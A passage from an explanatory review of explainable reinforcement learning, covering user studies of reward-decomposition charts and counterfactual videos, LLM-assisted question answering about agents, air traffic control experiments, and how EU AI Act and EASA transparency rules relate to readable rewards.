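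In the highway study, each agent lost 3 points for a crash, but the chart had bars only for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. An operator couldn't have used it to see how much the risk of a crash affected a decision, which was the most important question for safety.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) kept the highway and the three bars, and added videos of what would have happened otherwise. The video follows the car for a few steps after its chosen action and, alongside, after its second-best one. The table gives the share of questions about priorities that people answered correctly:

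| Explanation | Separate groups (115 people) | Everyone saw all three (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary videos | 31% | not included |
| Videos of both outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Bars and videos of both outcomes | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, people did significantly better with the combination than with either part alone. Participants in the smaller study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but it can't explain the result of the larger study, which used separate groups. People who had only the bars saw them for the chosen action, whereas people who had the combination saw bars for both actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from comparing two sets of bars, as in the table for the car, and not from the video.

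People tended not to prefer the explanations that worked best. In the smaller study, 53% ranked the combination last and 57% ranked the outcome videos first. In the larger one, the group with the highest average satisfaction (5.4 out of 7) answered only 31% of the questions correctly, though the differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant. A developer who chose an operator's display by asking people which one they liked could easily choose one that works less well.

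### Asking questions in words

An operator may not know which chart to ask for. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn a question into a suitable analysis. The agent in the paper controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks and must keep the levels in the lower two near their targets. A user can ask which measurements influenced an action, what the agent expects to gain from it, or what would happen under another plan, such as simply switching the pumps on and off.

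To answer questions about expected rewards, a language model rewrites the reward code to return each part separately. The program then runs the policy in a simulator and adds up each part, which avoids retraining the agent. The chart shows the simulator's predictions rather than the agent's estimates when it chose. These predictions may be more useful to an operator who wants to know what will happen next, provided the simulator is accurate. Because a language model rewrites the code, the program should check that the parts add up to the original reward at every step.

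In one example, a user asks what would happen if the agent did the opposite, to stop the level in one tank from briefly moving the wrong way. The simulation shows that this would fix the problem in that tank but make it worse in the other, and worsen control overall. This explains the agent's odd-looking action, which neither the reward formula nor a single bar chart would have done.

Kim and colleagues measured how often the system chose the right type of analysis for 90 questions they had generated. GPT-4.1 did so 97.5% of the time with some worked examples in its instructions and 96.6% without. These figures don't measure whether the written explanations were correct, which the researchers judged by looking at examples, and no operators took part.

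### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control is a natural place to test these methods because controllers are trained operators who already weigh safety against delay when they resolve conflicts between aircraft. *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) splits an agent's Q-value into a part for safety and a part for reaching the destination. A Delft master's thesis, *Towards Explainable Automation for Air Traffic Control using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hermans, 2021), also applies reward decomposition to the controller's job.

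Saliency maps are easier to add to an agent after training, but an example from Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, shows how they can mislead. Their agent steers one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone that is always in the middle of the grid. The map gives the zone's coordinates the most weight as the aircraft passes close by, which looks like sensible caution. If those coordinates never changed in training, however, the agent could not learn how moving the zone should affect its choices, so its sensitivity to them could be accidental. No controllers took part in the study, and the researchers plan to add reward decomposition, among other things.

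Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli ran simulations in which 34 working air traffic controllers received advice on resolving conflicts between aircraft. They varied how much the display showed of the basis for the advice and how closely the advice matched each controller's own style. The match affected whether controllers accepted the advice and how they rated it. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, apparently from the same project, describes the closest match as a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solution. The "optimal" advice came from a reinforcement learning system with a reward function.

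Acceptance is a poor measure of understanding. An air traffic controller may accept advice because it matches what they would have done anyway, without knowing the system's reasons. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, is consistent with this. It found that controllers clearly need explanations when they have to document a decision, but are less likely to want one when the advice agrees with their own approach.

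None of this work tests whether reward bars help a trained operator catch a bad decision. Researchers could test this by giving controllers or doctors a mix of safe and unsafe advice, as the intensive-care simulation did, and counting how often they reject each kind with and without the bars. They should include cases in which the agent's estimates are wrong, since a chart that looks certain might make people more willing to accept a mistake.

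### What the rules ask for

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover a system's capabilities, limitations, known risks and oversight measures and, where applicable, include information that helps to explain its output. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's relevant limits, notice when it goes wrong, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it.

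These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that a law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act itself, such as some systems in critical infrastructure. The later date is for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, probably including software for choosing drug doses. For cars and aircraft, the Act works mostly through those industries' own rules, which the EU must write with the same requirements in mind.

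Neither article requires a readable reward. A developer could use a neural reward model and still comply if operators had enough reliable information to interpret the output and intervene. Publishing a short reward formula would not be enough, because a formula doesn't explain a particular dose or show where the policy fails. The closest the Act comes to requiring information about the reward is its rule that technical documentation for regulators include what the system is designed to optimise for. That information is for an auditor, and a description of a learned reward might meet the requirement.

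According to Mehmeti and colleagues, EASA, the European aviation safety agency, similarly distinguishes explanations for developers, for the people who use a system in operation, and for those who govern and maintain it afterwards. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks for operational explanations that are clear and let the user judge whether a decision is appropriate. Their detail should suit the task and the user's expertise, and their timing should suit the urgency of the situation. The paper doesn't require a readable reward either.

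Reward bars could meet part of that request if the developer had checked the estimates behind them, but reading them in time would be harder. People in the strategy-game study sometimes ran out of time with eight minutes per decision, and a controller separating two aircraft has far less. A minimal explanation such as "collision risk outweighs lost progress" is short enough to read in that time, but these user studies of reward decomposition all tested the full bars.
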